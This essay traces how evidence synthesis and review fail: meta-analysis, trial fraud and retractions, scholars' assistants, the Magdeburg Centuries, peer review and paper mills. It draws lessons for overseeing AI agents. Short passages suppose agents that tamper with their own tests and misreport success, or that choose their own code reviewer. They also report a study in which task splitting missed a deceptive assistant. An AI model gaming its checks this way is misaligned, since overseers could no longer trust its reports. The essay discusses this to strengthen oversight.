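The pooled estimate is (0.0625 × 6 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 3.5) / 0.5625, or about 3.6. Each trial's interval includes zero, so an expert reading the trials one at a time could fairly call the drug unproven, but the pooled interval excludes zero. Something similar happened with the clot-dissolving drugs.

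The formula assumes that all the trials estimate the same effect. If their patients or doses differ, reviewers often add a term to each *s*² to account for real differences between trials, which makes the weights more equal. The formula also assumes that the trials' errors are independent and that every *y* and *s* comes from a real trial and is honestly reported.

### Cochrane and the growth in reviews

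In 1979, the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane criticized his profession for having no regularly updated critical summary of all the relevant randomized trials. Bastian, Glasziou and Chalmers (2010), in *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day*, describe how researchers on pregnancy and childbirth began publishing regularly updated electronic reviews in 1988. Their work became the model for the Cochrane Collaboration, which started in 1993 and set out to do the same for all of health care. Many trials were missing from the electronic indexes, so thousands of volunteers searched for them in databases, journals and conference proceedings, sometimes by hand.

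About 14 reports of trials were appearing each day when Cochrane complained. In 2010, Bastian and colleagues reported 75 trials and 11 systematic reviews a day, and noted that keeping up with the reviews had become as hard as keeping up with the trials had been in 1979. *Epistemonikos* (2020), which describes a database for finding reviews, gives a figure of 104 reviews a day.

When Bastian and colleagues wrote, most trials had not been included in any systematic review, partly because many reviews overlapped. Traditional, unsystematic reviews had multiplied even faster than systematic ones. Systematic reviews had also grown longer. An early Cochrane review might run to 10 or 20 pages, whereas a review from a government agency could run to several hundred and was often longer than the reports of all its trials combined. Their length is a little like that of Baillet's nine volumes of judgments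 on books, but the extra pages in systematic reviews were meant to make them more reliable.

The extra rigor meant that reviewers could answer fewer questions. A systematic review takes an average of 881 person-hours over 463 days, according to *The automation of relevant trial registration screening for systematic review updates*. Half of all updates take more than five years to appear, and Cochrane could not keep even half of its reviews current. Bastian and colleagues suggested that medicine might have to choose between elaborate reviews of a quarter of the questions and leaner reviews of most of them. Leaner reviews look better at least for updates, since few updates substantially change a review's conclusion.

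### How accurate AI reviewers are

AI could make that choice unnecessary by doing most of the reading. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, built a system called otto-SR and compared it with the traditional method of using two human reviewers. When screening papers, otto-SR kept 96.7 percent of the relevant ones, compared with 81.7 percent for the humans, and both were equally good at rejecting irrelevant papers. When copying data out of the papers, otto-SR was 93.1 percent accurate, compared with 79.7 percent for the humans.

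They then used the system to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which they equate to about 12 years of human work. That estimate may be too high, since 881 hours is about half a working year, though Cochrane reviews probably take more work than most. Six years would still be a huge saving.

Other tests of paper selection also favor language models. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, which drew on 23 Cochrane reviews, the best model caught every relevant paper in a test set of 800, while the best human caught 77.5 percent. Unlike the results of a real search, though, the set was balanced between relevant and irrelevant papers. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) tested three models on five reviews in which as few as 20 of nearly 4,000 papers qualified. Two of the models kept at least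 90 percent of the qualifying papers at the first stage, and the third kept between 77 and 89 percent. Missing 10 percent of 20 papers means losing two trials, which can change a pooled estimate considerably. But the three models, which included Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind current ones, so their misses are poor evidence of what current models would miss.

The human answers used to judge models are also unreliable. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) describes a team that spent most of 2024 extracting data from 536 papers on simulations of COVID-19. The team's trained reviewers agreed with one another only 74 percent of the time. With this much disagreement, a model that differs from one reviewer may well be right.

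Cochrane is nonetheless cautious about AI. *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, from the New York Medical College library, summarizes a joint statement that Cochrane and three similar organizations issued in November 2025. Under the statement, authors remain responsible for any use of AI and must show that it doesn't compromise the review. Knowledgespeak (2026) reports that Cochrane also chose AI tools from 48 submissions to test in real reviews, with final results due in late 2026. One reason to want such a test is that published evaluations seldom came with safeguards that a reader could verify, as Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*.

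All of these tests measure whether the AI found the right papers and copied their results correctly, so a system that scored 100 percent would also copy any fabricated results in those papers.

### The ivermectin trials

Ivermectin is a cheap antiparasitic drug that many people hoped would treat COVID-19. *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics* (2026) describes early trials that were mostly small and differed in dose, timing and what they measured. In some trials, doctors or patients knew who was getting the drug. Meta-analysis seemed well suited to such scattered evidence, and several groups that pooled the trials reported large benefits.

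One of the most favorable trials of ivermectin for COVID-19, led by Ahmed Elgazzar in Egypt, reported a 90 percent benefit. In an Argentine trial, 14 of the 250 people on ivermectin went to the hospital, compared with 21 of the 251 on a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. i-Base's *Reviews of ivermectin for COVID-19* reported both results, but a late note said that Elgazzar's paper had been withdrawn because of serious irregularities in its data, and that the pooled results that relied on it would change significantly.

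The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Ivermectin* that some epidemiologists and reporters obtained the trial's individual patient records. Some patients had apparently died before the trial began. Other records looked as if someone had copied the same four patients repeatedly. Alexander concludes that either the trial never took place or someone had heavily edited the data. Without the trial, much of the benefit in the meta-analyses disappeared.

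Pooling makes this kind of failure easy. Suppose someone adds an invented fourth trial to the three in the table, with a reduction of 12 points and a standard error of 1. Its weight is 1, more than the other three combined, and it raises the pooled estimate from 3.6 to 9.0. Reviewers who test whether their trials agree would probably notice. A careful forger would instead report a reduction of 4 points with the same standard error. The invented trial would still supply 64 percent of the weight, but the estimate would hardly move, and the result would look more certain because its interval would shrink from 0.9–6.2 to 2.3–5.4.

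Appraising trials for bias offers little protection against fraud, because reviewers mostly judge a trial's reported methods, and a forger can describe an excellent design. In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) therefore also checked the raw data where they could. Of the four prevention trials they found, they rated one potentially fraudulent and two at high risk of bias. Ivermectin had no significant effect on confirmed infections. Hill had also led an earlier meta-analysis that included Elgazzar's trial, and his team had to redo the analysis.

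The argument over ivermectin continued after one trial was removed. One website pooled 29 studies and estimated that the drug cut the risk by two-thirds, with a narrow margin of error. *Exploring some questions about meta-analysis (using ivermectin as an example)* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues in response that many of those studies were very bad and that the first step is to throw out any with "huge unknown biases". That is sound advice, but a reviewer who has only the published averages may not know which studies have such biases.

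Jack Lawrence, Kyle Sheldrick and colleagues proposed a stricter rule in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. According to Scimex's *Flaws in ivermectin data suggest COVID-19 meta-analyses need rethinking*, they wanted reviewers to exclude any trial whose individual patient data they could not see. A 2022 letter in the same journal, *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence*, disagreed. The rule would exclude honest trials whose authors cannot or will not share their files, and requesting files takes time that a pandemic may not allow.

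Later evidence partly supports both sides. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2026) pooled 40 randomized trials and found no significant effect on deaths, whether or not it included the trials at high risk of bias. So bad trials did not change the result once there were enough good ones. Early in the pandemic, doctors deciding whether to prescribe ivermectin did not yet have enough good trials, and Lawrence's rule would have been the better guide for them.

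### When trials are retracted

Ivermectin attracted unusual scrutiny, but Xu, Fan and colleagues looked for the same problem across medicine in a project called VITALITY, reported in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025). They identified 1,330 retracted randomized trials and found 312 of them in the meta-analyses of 847 systematic reviews. They then recalculated 3,902 of these meta-analyses without the retracted trials.

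When retracted trials were removed from the meta-analyses that contained them, the pooled effect reversed direction in 8.4 percent. In 16.0 percent, the result gained or lost statistical significance, and in 15.7 percent the size of the effect changed by more than half. Meta-analyses with few trials were the most likely to change. At least 157 medical guidelines drew on reviews whose conclusions changed substantially.

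One review compared two drugs for nausea after surgery, droperidol and granisetron. Its 19 trials suggested that patients on droperidol were 36 percent more likely to feel sick than those on granisetron. Journals later retracted 16 of the 19, and the other three showed no clear difference. The review's evidence on whether droperidol causes dizziness came from eight trials, all retracted.

About 38 percent of the reviews came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted, which their authors could have discovered by checking a database. The other reviews came out before any retraction, so a check would not have helped. CRESS, a French research center, reports a similar pattern in a 2025 study of 50 affected reviews in leading medical journals, 74 percent of which appeared before the retraction. Half of the retractions in VITALITY took more than 21 months, and a quarter took more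 than seven years. Most of the affected reviews were never corrected. Retractions also include only the cases that somebody caught, and *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on the study, describes them as a small part of a much larger problem.

Still, Xu and colleagues could do this study only because the reviewers had followed a written procedure. After setting aside reviews that did not report the data for each trial, they reproduced the original result in 95 percent of the eligible meta-analyses. They could then see exactly what each retracted trial had contributed, which would be impossible with an expert's essay. The procedure lets others check the reviewers' work, but it gives almost no protection against false results in the studies being summarized.

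### Reading summaries of AI work

The same division applies when a person reads a model's summary of other AI systems' work. Suppose agents run 500 experiments on whether a new training method makes a model more honest, and another model summarizes the results for her. She can have the summarizer fix the rules for which experiments count before it sees any results, list each one it excludes with the reason, and attach the numbers behind every average. A second person or a separate program can then repeat the calculation, which would catch a summarizer that quietly dropped the failures.

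Meta-analysis would not catch an agent that tampered with its own test and reported a success. Five hundred experiments may also be much weaker evidence than they seem. If all the agents are copies of one model and misread the same instruction, their results will all be wrong in the same direction, and pooling them will narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

The overseer has some advantages over a medical reviewer. A laboratory can log every experiment from the start, so unfavorable results cannot go unpublished as they often do in medicine. Lawrence's rule would be hard to enforce on hospitals around the world, but a laboratory owns its raw records and can refuse to count any experiment whose full log is missing. Someone independent still has to inspect some of the logs.

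Corrections could also reach readers faster. Xu and colleagues needed 60 trained volunteers to extract the data for their recalculations, years after many of the reviews had appeared. A laboratory that records which experiments each summary used can recalculate all the affected summaries the day somebody finds a faulty experiment, and tell the people who relied on them.

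## Handing scholarly work to assistants and teams

The VITALITY project needed 60 trained volunteers to extract its data. Scholars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries also handed work to assistants, but most had only a few, who lived in the household, and the scholars seldom wrote down rules for the work.

### Inside the scholar's household

Blair found that almost every scholar who could afford help paid for it, though pictures from the period often show the scholar alone with his books. Helpers took dictation, copied letters and manuscripts, filed notes and made indexes. Some read books for their employer and chose which passages to keep. Wives and children helped too. The naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi thanked his wife for assembling his five-volume *Lexicon of Inanimate Things*, which probably meant gluing his slips of notes in alphabetical order. In the eighteenth century, the librarian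 Wilhelm Heinse even chose what his master, the archbishop of Mainz, should read.

Erasmus paid his assistants more when he trusted them more. When he was poor, he relied on a boy of 12 to 16 who copied for him in return for room, board and the chance to learn. From 1516 he could afford to pay a servant, usually a poor student in his early twenties, who earned between 20 and 32 florins a year plus his keep. These servants corrected proofs, compared and translated texts, and carried messages. Erasmus gave the title of amanuensis, the usual word for a scholar's secretary, to only three favorites, who earned more and had his full confidence. One of them, Gilbert Cousin, wrote letters for Erasmus when he was incapacitated and contributed to some of his commentaries.

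An assistant who knew his master's work was evidently hard to replace. When Cousin left in 1535 after four years, Erasmus tried to win him back with a lighter workload and a share of any gifts, but failed. He promised the next servant 200 florins for staying until Erasmus died, which was more than six years' pay at his highest rate.

Some of these arrangements ended badly. One of Montaigne's secretaries ran off with part of the manuscript of the *Essays*, which nobody ever recovered. The classicist J. J. Scaliger paid a heavy ransom for an annotated copy of Plautus that a servant had stolen. Erasmus reportedly came across a printed book that he had dictated in haste to a student, who had published it under his own name. Other scholars complained that assistants made copying errors or added to texts without permission.

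An added sentence or a skipped passage is much easier to overlook than a missing manuscript, so the complaints show that assistants made mistakes but not how often. Nobody seems to have counted the mistakes, so we have no miss rate for this method like the one we have for medical abstracts.

### Can an assistant learn judgment?

Teachers seldom objected to having someone else copy excerpts, but there was dispute over whether that person could also choose them. In the fifteenth century, Guarino da Verona suggested that a young nobleman could have a servant write in his notebook, as long as the nobleman chose and dictated each excerpt.

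The Jesuit Jeremias Drexel held that your own notes are the best notes, and that one page of them is worth 10, 20 or even 100 pages of someone else's. He argued that helpers miss things because they are not curious or are in a hurry, and garble some of what they do find. Francis Bacon, writing in the 1620s for gentlemen with political ambitions, said they could have others read for them, but "only in the less important arguments and the meaner sort of books". This rule is hard to apply, because someone has to judge a book's importance before anybody has read it. In private, Bacon advised a cousin against relying on others' reading but then explained how to choose good "gatherers" and "abridgers", so he must have expected the cousin to use them anyway.

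About fifty years after Drexel, the German scholar Daniel Georg Morhof advised readers to employ learned assistants if they could afford them, but said the assistants had to use their employer's judgment when collecting notes. He seems to have shared Drexel's view that the master's judgment should govern the notes, but he thought a good assistant could learn it.

The best example in support of Morhof's view is Thomas Ken, the scribe of the English gentleman William Drake. According to Blair, Ken picked up his employer's judgment so well that the two men's reading notes are nearly alike. He became Drake's close friend and, after many years of service, his heir. This is only one case, and few employers could have waited as long for an assistant to learn. The similarity of the notes shows only that Ken had learned Drake's judgment, which may not have been good.

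AI developers do something similar when they train a model to imitate human judgments. People judge a sample of outputs, the model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then use it to evaluate far more outputs than people could. Like Ken, the model can save people a great deal of reading, but it is less useful as a second opinion. Suppose Drake overlooks one important passage in five. If Ken overlooked just as many, but independently of Drake, the two of them reading the same book would together miss only one in 25. If Ken has learned exactly what Drake finds interesting, he will overlook the same passages, and they will still miss one in five.

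### How indexing became mechanical

Views about which scholarly work required judgment changed over time. In 1526 Erasmus thought the index to his *Adages* important enough to improve it himself, with his amanuensis Nicolas Cannius. In 1548 Conrad Gesner still proudly explained his indexing method in detail. By 1664 the Spanish theologian Juan Caramuel told readers who were making an index to have someone else cut the written sheets into slips: "do not do it yourself: indeed this work is mechanical". He wanted four or six servants or friends to sort the slips on large tables. Scaliger said he had indexed a large collection of inscriptions "as a servant".

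Indexing had become common and well understood by then, so a scholar could explain most of it to a helper in a few sentences. Caramuel still had the scholar mark the passages that belonged in the index, and servants did the rest. Vincent Placcius, a professor in Hamburg, recommended a similar division of work for notes kept on slips in a special cabinet. The scholar wrote each note and chose its heading, and anyone who could read could then file it.

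It also helped that mistakes in the delegated part were fairly easy to find. A reader who looks up an entry and finds nothing on the page knows that something went wrong. It is harder to notice that the scholar failed to mark an important passage, because the index has no entry pointing to it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for work that people delegate to AI systems. If success depends on an objective fact, the delegator can set strict pass-or-fail terms. If it depends on preference, as in designing a logo, a person usually has to specify what they want and give feedback several times. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle which tasks an overseer can safely delegate. Whether a program contains a security flaw is an objective fact, yet finding the flaw can take a great deal of judgment.

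Most scholars set these boundaries for themselves and one or two helpers. A larger project needed written rules and several ranks of workers.

### The Magdeburg Centuries

Matthias Flacius, a Lutheran theologian from Istria, wanted a complete history of the Church that would show how Rome had corrupted Christianity and Luther had restored it. In 1553 he proposed that two people gather the material and a third write it up, in imitation of bees making honey (Ilić 2014, *Theologian of Sin and Grace*). The project soon outgrew this plan. Blair describes a team of fifteen that produced thirteen volumes between 1559 and 1574, known as the Magdeburg Centuries because each volume covered one century.

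The Catholic Encyclopedia's 1908 article *Centuriators of Magdeburg* describes how the team was ranked. Seven junior assistants copied extracts from early Christian writers according to a fixed plan. Two more experienced scholars, called architects, grouped the extracts and submitted them to a board of six editors, which included Flacius and the pastor Johannes Wigand. If the editors approved the material, the team wrote it up as chapters, which the editors examined before the final copy was made. The seven assistants, two architects and six editors add up to Blair's fifteen, though the editors also had their own assistants.

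The volumes used the same sixteen headings, including persecutions, heresies, councils and miracles. These made it possible to combine extracts from several people and to follow one subject through thirteen centuries. But the two rounds of approval covered only what the assistants had brought back. The article describes no step at which an editor returned to the sources to check for omissions.

The team did have rules for judging sources. Harald Bollbuck describes a set from April 1556 in a chapter of *Matthias Flacius Illyricus* (Dingel, Hund and Ilić, 2019). The team had to check whether a text's style and vocabulary fitted its supposed author, look for anachronisms, and consult other trustworthy writers. Using these methods, the team recognized that a group of letters attributed to early popes was a single body of forgeries. On this point the team did better than its founder, Flacius,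 who had accepted some of the letters as genuine in a book of 1556.

Flacius and his colleagues also asked outsiders for advice. Gesner disapproved of the method. John Calvin suggested arranging the history by topic, but much of the work on the first three centuries was done by the time his answer arrived. The jurist François Baudouin wanted the team to weigh the truthfulness of each witness and each piece of testimony more carefully. The team turned his main criticisms into 42 rules but could not agree with him on the essentials, and they parted.

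The most serious charge against the Centuries is that the plan determined what the assistants would find. A 1554 version of the plan, by Flacius or one of his followers, survives in translation as German History Intersections' *Advice or Reflection*. It required the history to begin with the pure teaching of Christ and the apostles, and then to show that their successors strayed further from it over time. The history also had to prove that in every age thousands of believers had understood religion better than the common crowd. The assistants in Magdeburg therefore knew the answer before they began reading, whereas the protocol of a systematic review fixes the question and the method in advance but leaves the answer open.

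According to Bollbuck, the team also used Lutheran doctrine as a test of historical truth. It assumed that early writers who agreed with the doctrine were passing on the teaching of the apostles and that those who disagreed had introduced errors, so no early text could count against the plan. When the team found that second-century writers such as Justin and Irenaeus departed from Lutheran doctrine on free will, it concluded that the corruption had begun very early.

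The story of Pope Joan shows how the team treated evidence it liked. Joan was supposedly a woman who disguised herself as a man, became pope in 854 and gave birth during a procession. The team knew that the historian Johannes Aventin had dismissed the story as an old wives' tale, and that Onofrio Panvinio had found no mention of her in the chronology written in her own time. It answered them with an eleventh-century chronicle that named her. Later copyists had inserted the mention of her, which the team may have had no way of knowing. But several details of the team's version match then-recent works by two Protestant polemicists more closely than they match any of the old chronicles.

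No minutes survived from a synod held in Frankfurt in 794, so the team took statements against the worship of images from a treatise of the period and presented them as the synod's replies to the pope, adding the words "the synod replies". A reader would have taken this for a record, though Bollbuck thinks the team regarded it as an authentic reconstruction.

The Catholic Encyclopedia criticizes the *Magdeburg Centuries* for "its grouping of facts coloured by party spirit". A Catholic reference work was not neutral about a book that called the pope Antichrist, but the Protestant historian G. Kawerau partly agreed. In CCEL's encyclopedia article *Magdeburg Centuries*, he wrote that hostility to Rome kept the team from an unprejudiced view of church history, but also "sharpened the vision" and contributed to its critical achievements. Both effects are plausible, because the team looked hard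 for flaws in documents that helped the papacy, such as the forged letters, and was less critical of those that hurt it.

The assistants did, however, include some inconvenient evidence. The Catholic Encyclopedia notes that Catholic opponents made good use of the Centuries' many admissions that characteristically Catholic teachings had appeared early. So the charge seems about half right, because the plan dictated the conclusion more strictly than the choice of extracts. Since the volumes consisted largely of quotations and extracts, opponents could draw a different conclusion from the same material. Cesare Baronius answered with a Catholic history in twelve volumes, but the first did not appear until 1588, 29 years after the Centuries began.

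### Splitting a task among machines

The AI technique closest to the Magdeburg team's method is iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the idea as breaking hard problems into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine. Suppose a person splits a question into five parts, gives each part to a copy of a weak model, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly. The person then splits a harder question into five parts and gives them to copies of the new model. After three rounds, her answer combines the equivalent of 125 small answers, though she never handles more than five at once.

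The method depends on how well she divides the original question. If she leaves out something important, none of the 125 small questions will cover it, even if every answer is correct.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) has since reported a similar case. A model divided items into smaller questions, people answered some of them, and the researchers combined the results. On items about whether an AI assistant was being deceptive, this method got every answer wrong. When the researchers read the smaller questions, they found that the questions covered what the conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so people never had a chance to answer the original question.

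*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that splitting helped with factual questions and reading comprehension. The poor result on deception may be easy to fix, because the fault lay in the instructions for splitting. For future work, the researchers suggest identifying the type of task first and, for deception, telling the model to ask whether the assistant's behavior in each section fits its stated goal. This should help when the overseer knows she is looking for deception, but it will help less with misbehavior that nobody has thought to ask about.

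The people in the experiment knew too little about the purpose of their questions to notice what was missing, while the Magdeburg assistants knew exactly what their employers hoped to prove, which gave them a reason to find it. An overseer therefore has to tell her helpers what she is looking for but not what she expects to find. For example, she can ask whether an agent changed any of its own tests without saying that she thinks it probably didn't.

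People may also be unable to split the hardest tasks. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that having people split tasks is difficult to extend to complex ones, and proposes training a stronger AI to do the splitting so that a human-level AI can judge each part. This would save the overseer a lot of work, but it is like letting an assistant at Magdeburg write the plan.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the experts by field instead of splitting the work. Each expert says only whether an answer from their own field is wrong. A heart specialist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the problem is not the heart. Such judgments are easier to get than full diagnoses, but each one gives the overseer much less information, since ruling out one of ten possible answers leaves nine.

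No matter who divides up the work, someone has to decide whether to accept the result, as the editors did in Magdeburg. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw work that AI agents had done for them. When these people missed a hidden defect, they had run tests and inspected outputs, but had not produced the evidence that would have exposed it. They were about equally confident on every task, although they were much better at finding defects on some tasks than on others. A supervisor's confidence in delegated work is therefore a poor guide to whether the work is sound.

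Reading the list of smaller questions is a quicker check than reading all the work. In the example above, dividing one question into 125 takes 31 splits, and the first produces only five questions. An overseer could read those five in a minute and ask whether correct answers to all of them would settle what she wanted to know. This check would probably have caught the mistake in the deception experiment.

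## Referees, and what happens when there are too few

A scholar with an assistant in the house could watch him work and read over his notes. An editor judging a paper has much less information, since the author is usually a stranger and the editor has often never studied the subject. Editors therefore ask a referee who knows the subject whether the paper should be published. Most referees do this unpaid, alongside their own research, so the method works only while enough experts are willing to do it.

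### What the early referees were for

Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society, started the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665 and chose its contents himself. The Society took over the journal in 1752, after critics mocked some of the papers in it, and gave the choice to a Committee of Papers, which voted on papers read at the Society's meetings. Moxham and Fyfe (2018) tell this history in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review*. The vote protected the Society's reputation, but the committee told readers that it chose papers for their subject or treatment, "without pretending to answer for the certainty of the facts".

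In 1831, the Cambridge scholar William Whewell proposed written reports, which he wanted the Society to publish to draw attention to good work. *Troubled from the start* (Csiszar, 2016) describes the first attempt, in which Whewell and John Lubbock reported on an astronomical paper by George Airy. Whewell wanted to explain why the paper mattered, while Lubbock wanted to point out its faults, and they struggled to agree on a text. The reports soon became confidential advice to the committee.

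Many journals did without outside referees for another century. *Nature* did not require them until 1973. In *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of "Peer Review" in the Cold War United States*, Baldwin (2018) links the spread of peer review to arguments over public money. In the 1970s, members of Congress questioned how scientists awarded grants. Scientists pointed to peer review as proof that they were accountable, and it became a mark of proper science in journals too.

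Refereeing had thus protected a society's reputation, advertised good papers and defended scientists' control over their funding. It could do all this even if referees missed most errors.

### How many planted errors referees find

A planted-error test directly measures the share of errors that referees miss. Experimenters insert known errors into a paper, send it to referees and count how many the referees report. The medical journal *BMJ* ran two of the best-known tests on its own referees.

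In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted and sent it to 420 referees, of whom 221 replied. The average referee commented on two of the weaknesses. Ten percent found four or more, and 16 percent found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from some referees nor requiring some to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found.

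*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) reports a trial that randomly assigned 607 referees to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. Each referee received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The referees found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, then 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made only a slight difference.

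So referees missed about 70 percent of the major errors. That figure somewhat understates their performance, because a referee who finds a fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the other eight errors. More than 60 percent of those who recommended rejection had noticed the bias in how the trial assigned patients, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the rest. Still, many referees were willing to let through a paper with nine major errors.

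Journals usually ask two or three referees, which should help. If each finds any given error with probability 0.29, and they work independently, three together find 1 − 0.71³, or about 64 percent. But some errors are easier to see than others. If a referee finds 60 percent of the most obvious third of errors and only 13 percent of the rest, the average referee still finds about 29 percent. Three together find only 54 percent, because at least one of them nearly always finds each obvious error, but all three miss most of the others.

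The planted errors were also visible in the text. Even a careful referee who sees only the manuscript has little chance of catching invented patient records like those in the Egyptian ivermectin trial.

### Two committees and the same papers

Machine learning conferences have tested whether a second set of referees would reach the same decision. NeurIPS, one of the largest, assigned about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports that the committees disagreed about 25.9 percent of these papers in 2014 and 23.0 percent in 2021. The conference had grown more than fivefold in between, so growth alone had not made its decisions less consistent.

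The 23 percent disagreement rate understates how much acceptance depends on the committee, because most submissions get rejected and it is easy to agree about those. If each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 230, then both accept 135 and each accepts 115 that the other rejects. Nearly half of the accepted papers would change if the other committee had decided. Two committees that chose at random would disagree on 375 papers on average, so the real ones do much better than chance. On the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they score about 0.39. Grant panels may do worse. According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), two panels that judged the same 65 medical grant proposals had a kappa of 0.23.

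Ordinary differences of opinion are enough to explain the disagreement, even if no referee was careless. *The Review Lottery* simulated pairs of committees for ICLR, another machine-learning conference. With three reviewers per paper, the simulation for 2021 gave almost exactly the disagreement that NeurIPS had observed. Many papers are close to the line between acceptance and rejection, and a conference with room for 250 has to reject some of them for slight reasons. Choosing at random between two equally good papers does science little harm, though it may matter a great deal to a student who needs the publication.

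In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked at what happened to the 2014 papers. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations. Among the rejected ones, many of which appeared elsewhere, papers with higher scores were later cited more. They concluded that the reviewers could identify poor papers well but not good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, as Greenberg's network showed, but the result fits the arithmetic above.

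Agreement would not prove accuracy either. Two committees can agree because both overlooked a fabricated result. Discussion can also produce agreement without improving the judgment. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* describes an experiment with panels modeled on those of the US National Institutes of Health, in which reviewers within a panel agreed more after discussion, but different panels agreed less with one another. Conference reviewers also tend to move toward their colleagues' scores. In one set of reviews with an author's reply, 62.8 percent of scores below the paper's average rose afterwards, compared with 20.2 percent of those above it. Three matching scores therefore give an editor less evidence after a discussion than before it.

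### How paper mills captured the editors at Hindawi

Even careful, independent referees can be useless if the wrong person chooses them. Hindawi, an open-access publisher that the American company Wiley bought in 2021, relied heavily on special issues. A special issue collects papers on one theme, and an outside academic, called the guest editor, picks the referees and decides what to accept. This let Hindawi publish far more papers than its own editors could have handled. Authors paid a fee for each published paper, so the company gained from every acceptance.

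Paper mills, businesses that write fake papers and sell authorship on them, also benefited. Some guest editors worked with them, and rings of reviewers and editors approved one another's papers. Hindawi announced 511 retractions in September 2022 and retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023. Van Noorden (2023) reported in *Nature* that journals worldwide had retracted a record 10,000-plus papers that year, most of them Hindawi's. Wiley then dropped the Hindawi name.

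Formally, these articles had gone through the same procedure as any other, with referees, reports and an editor's decision. A third or fourth referee would have made no difference, because the guest editor would have chosen them too. Investigators found the fraud largely by looking across many papers for suspicious patterns in who had reviewed what, which no single referee could see.

Flacius and his colleagues examined what their assistants at Magdeburg brought back, whereas Hindawi let its guest editors control both the reading and the approval. The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. If an agent that writes code can also choose which agent reviews that code, or write the reviewer's instructions, the overseer may receive a complete set of meaningless approvals.

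### The shortage of reviewers

The number of papers has since grown much faster than expected. AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, from 75,000 authors (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) puts the initial submissions at more than 30,000, of which 22,977 went on to full review. The organizers recruited a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the size of the previous one.

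AAAI had more committee members than papers to review, but every paper in full review needed at least two human reviews, or about 46,000 in all, and the papers that survived the first round needed more. A conference that triples its committee in one year also has to take people with less experience. It can fill its committee, but it runs short of time from people who know the subject well.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the problem as an inequality. Careful review is possible only while *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of submissions in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. When the load exceeds capacity, some papers go unread or all of them get less attention. There is evidence of the second effect in patent offices, where examiners whose promotion gives them fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents,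 which are less valid on average. Overloaded reviewers may therefore become lenient rather than slow, and leniency is harder to notice than a backlog.

Peer review already shows signs of this. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at the NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. A referee could have caught these by looking them up. They are a little like errors planted to test referees, but they don't give a miss rate, because nobody counted the papers that referees rejected for the same reason.

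Naito's main argument is that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year, adding reviewers only postpones the point at which it exceeds capacity. With growth at rate *g*, multiplying capacity by *k* gains ln *k* / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 30 percent growth, doubling the number of reviewers gains 2.6 years. A tool that permanently removed 95 percent of the work would gain 11.4 years, which Naito still counts as postponement. That seems too gloomy, because 11 years is a long time to find something better. But the calculation explains why recruiting drives keep failing, and why Naito prefers to limit how much work enters review.

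### arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv, the main site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, has now tried such a limit. It does not referee papers. Volunteer moderators only check that each one is a genuine piece of research and belongs on the site, but even this lighter check ran out of people.

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took eight years to double and then only two to double again. In September 2026, the staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets. At the recent growth rate of about 40 percent a year, doubling the number of moderators would gain about two years by Naito's formula.

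arXiv had already tightened its rules several times. As Gault (2026) recounts, it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, blaming low-effort AI-written ones, though authors can still post those that have passed peer review elsewhere. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to find an established author to endorse them. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. From October 1, each person may submit only two papers a month and have only three under consideration at once.

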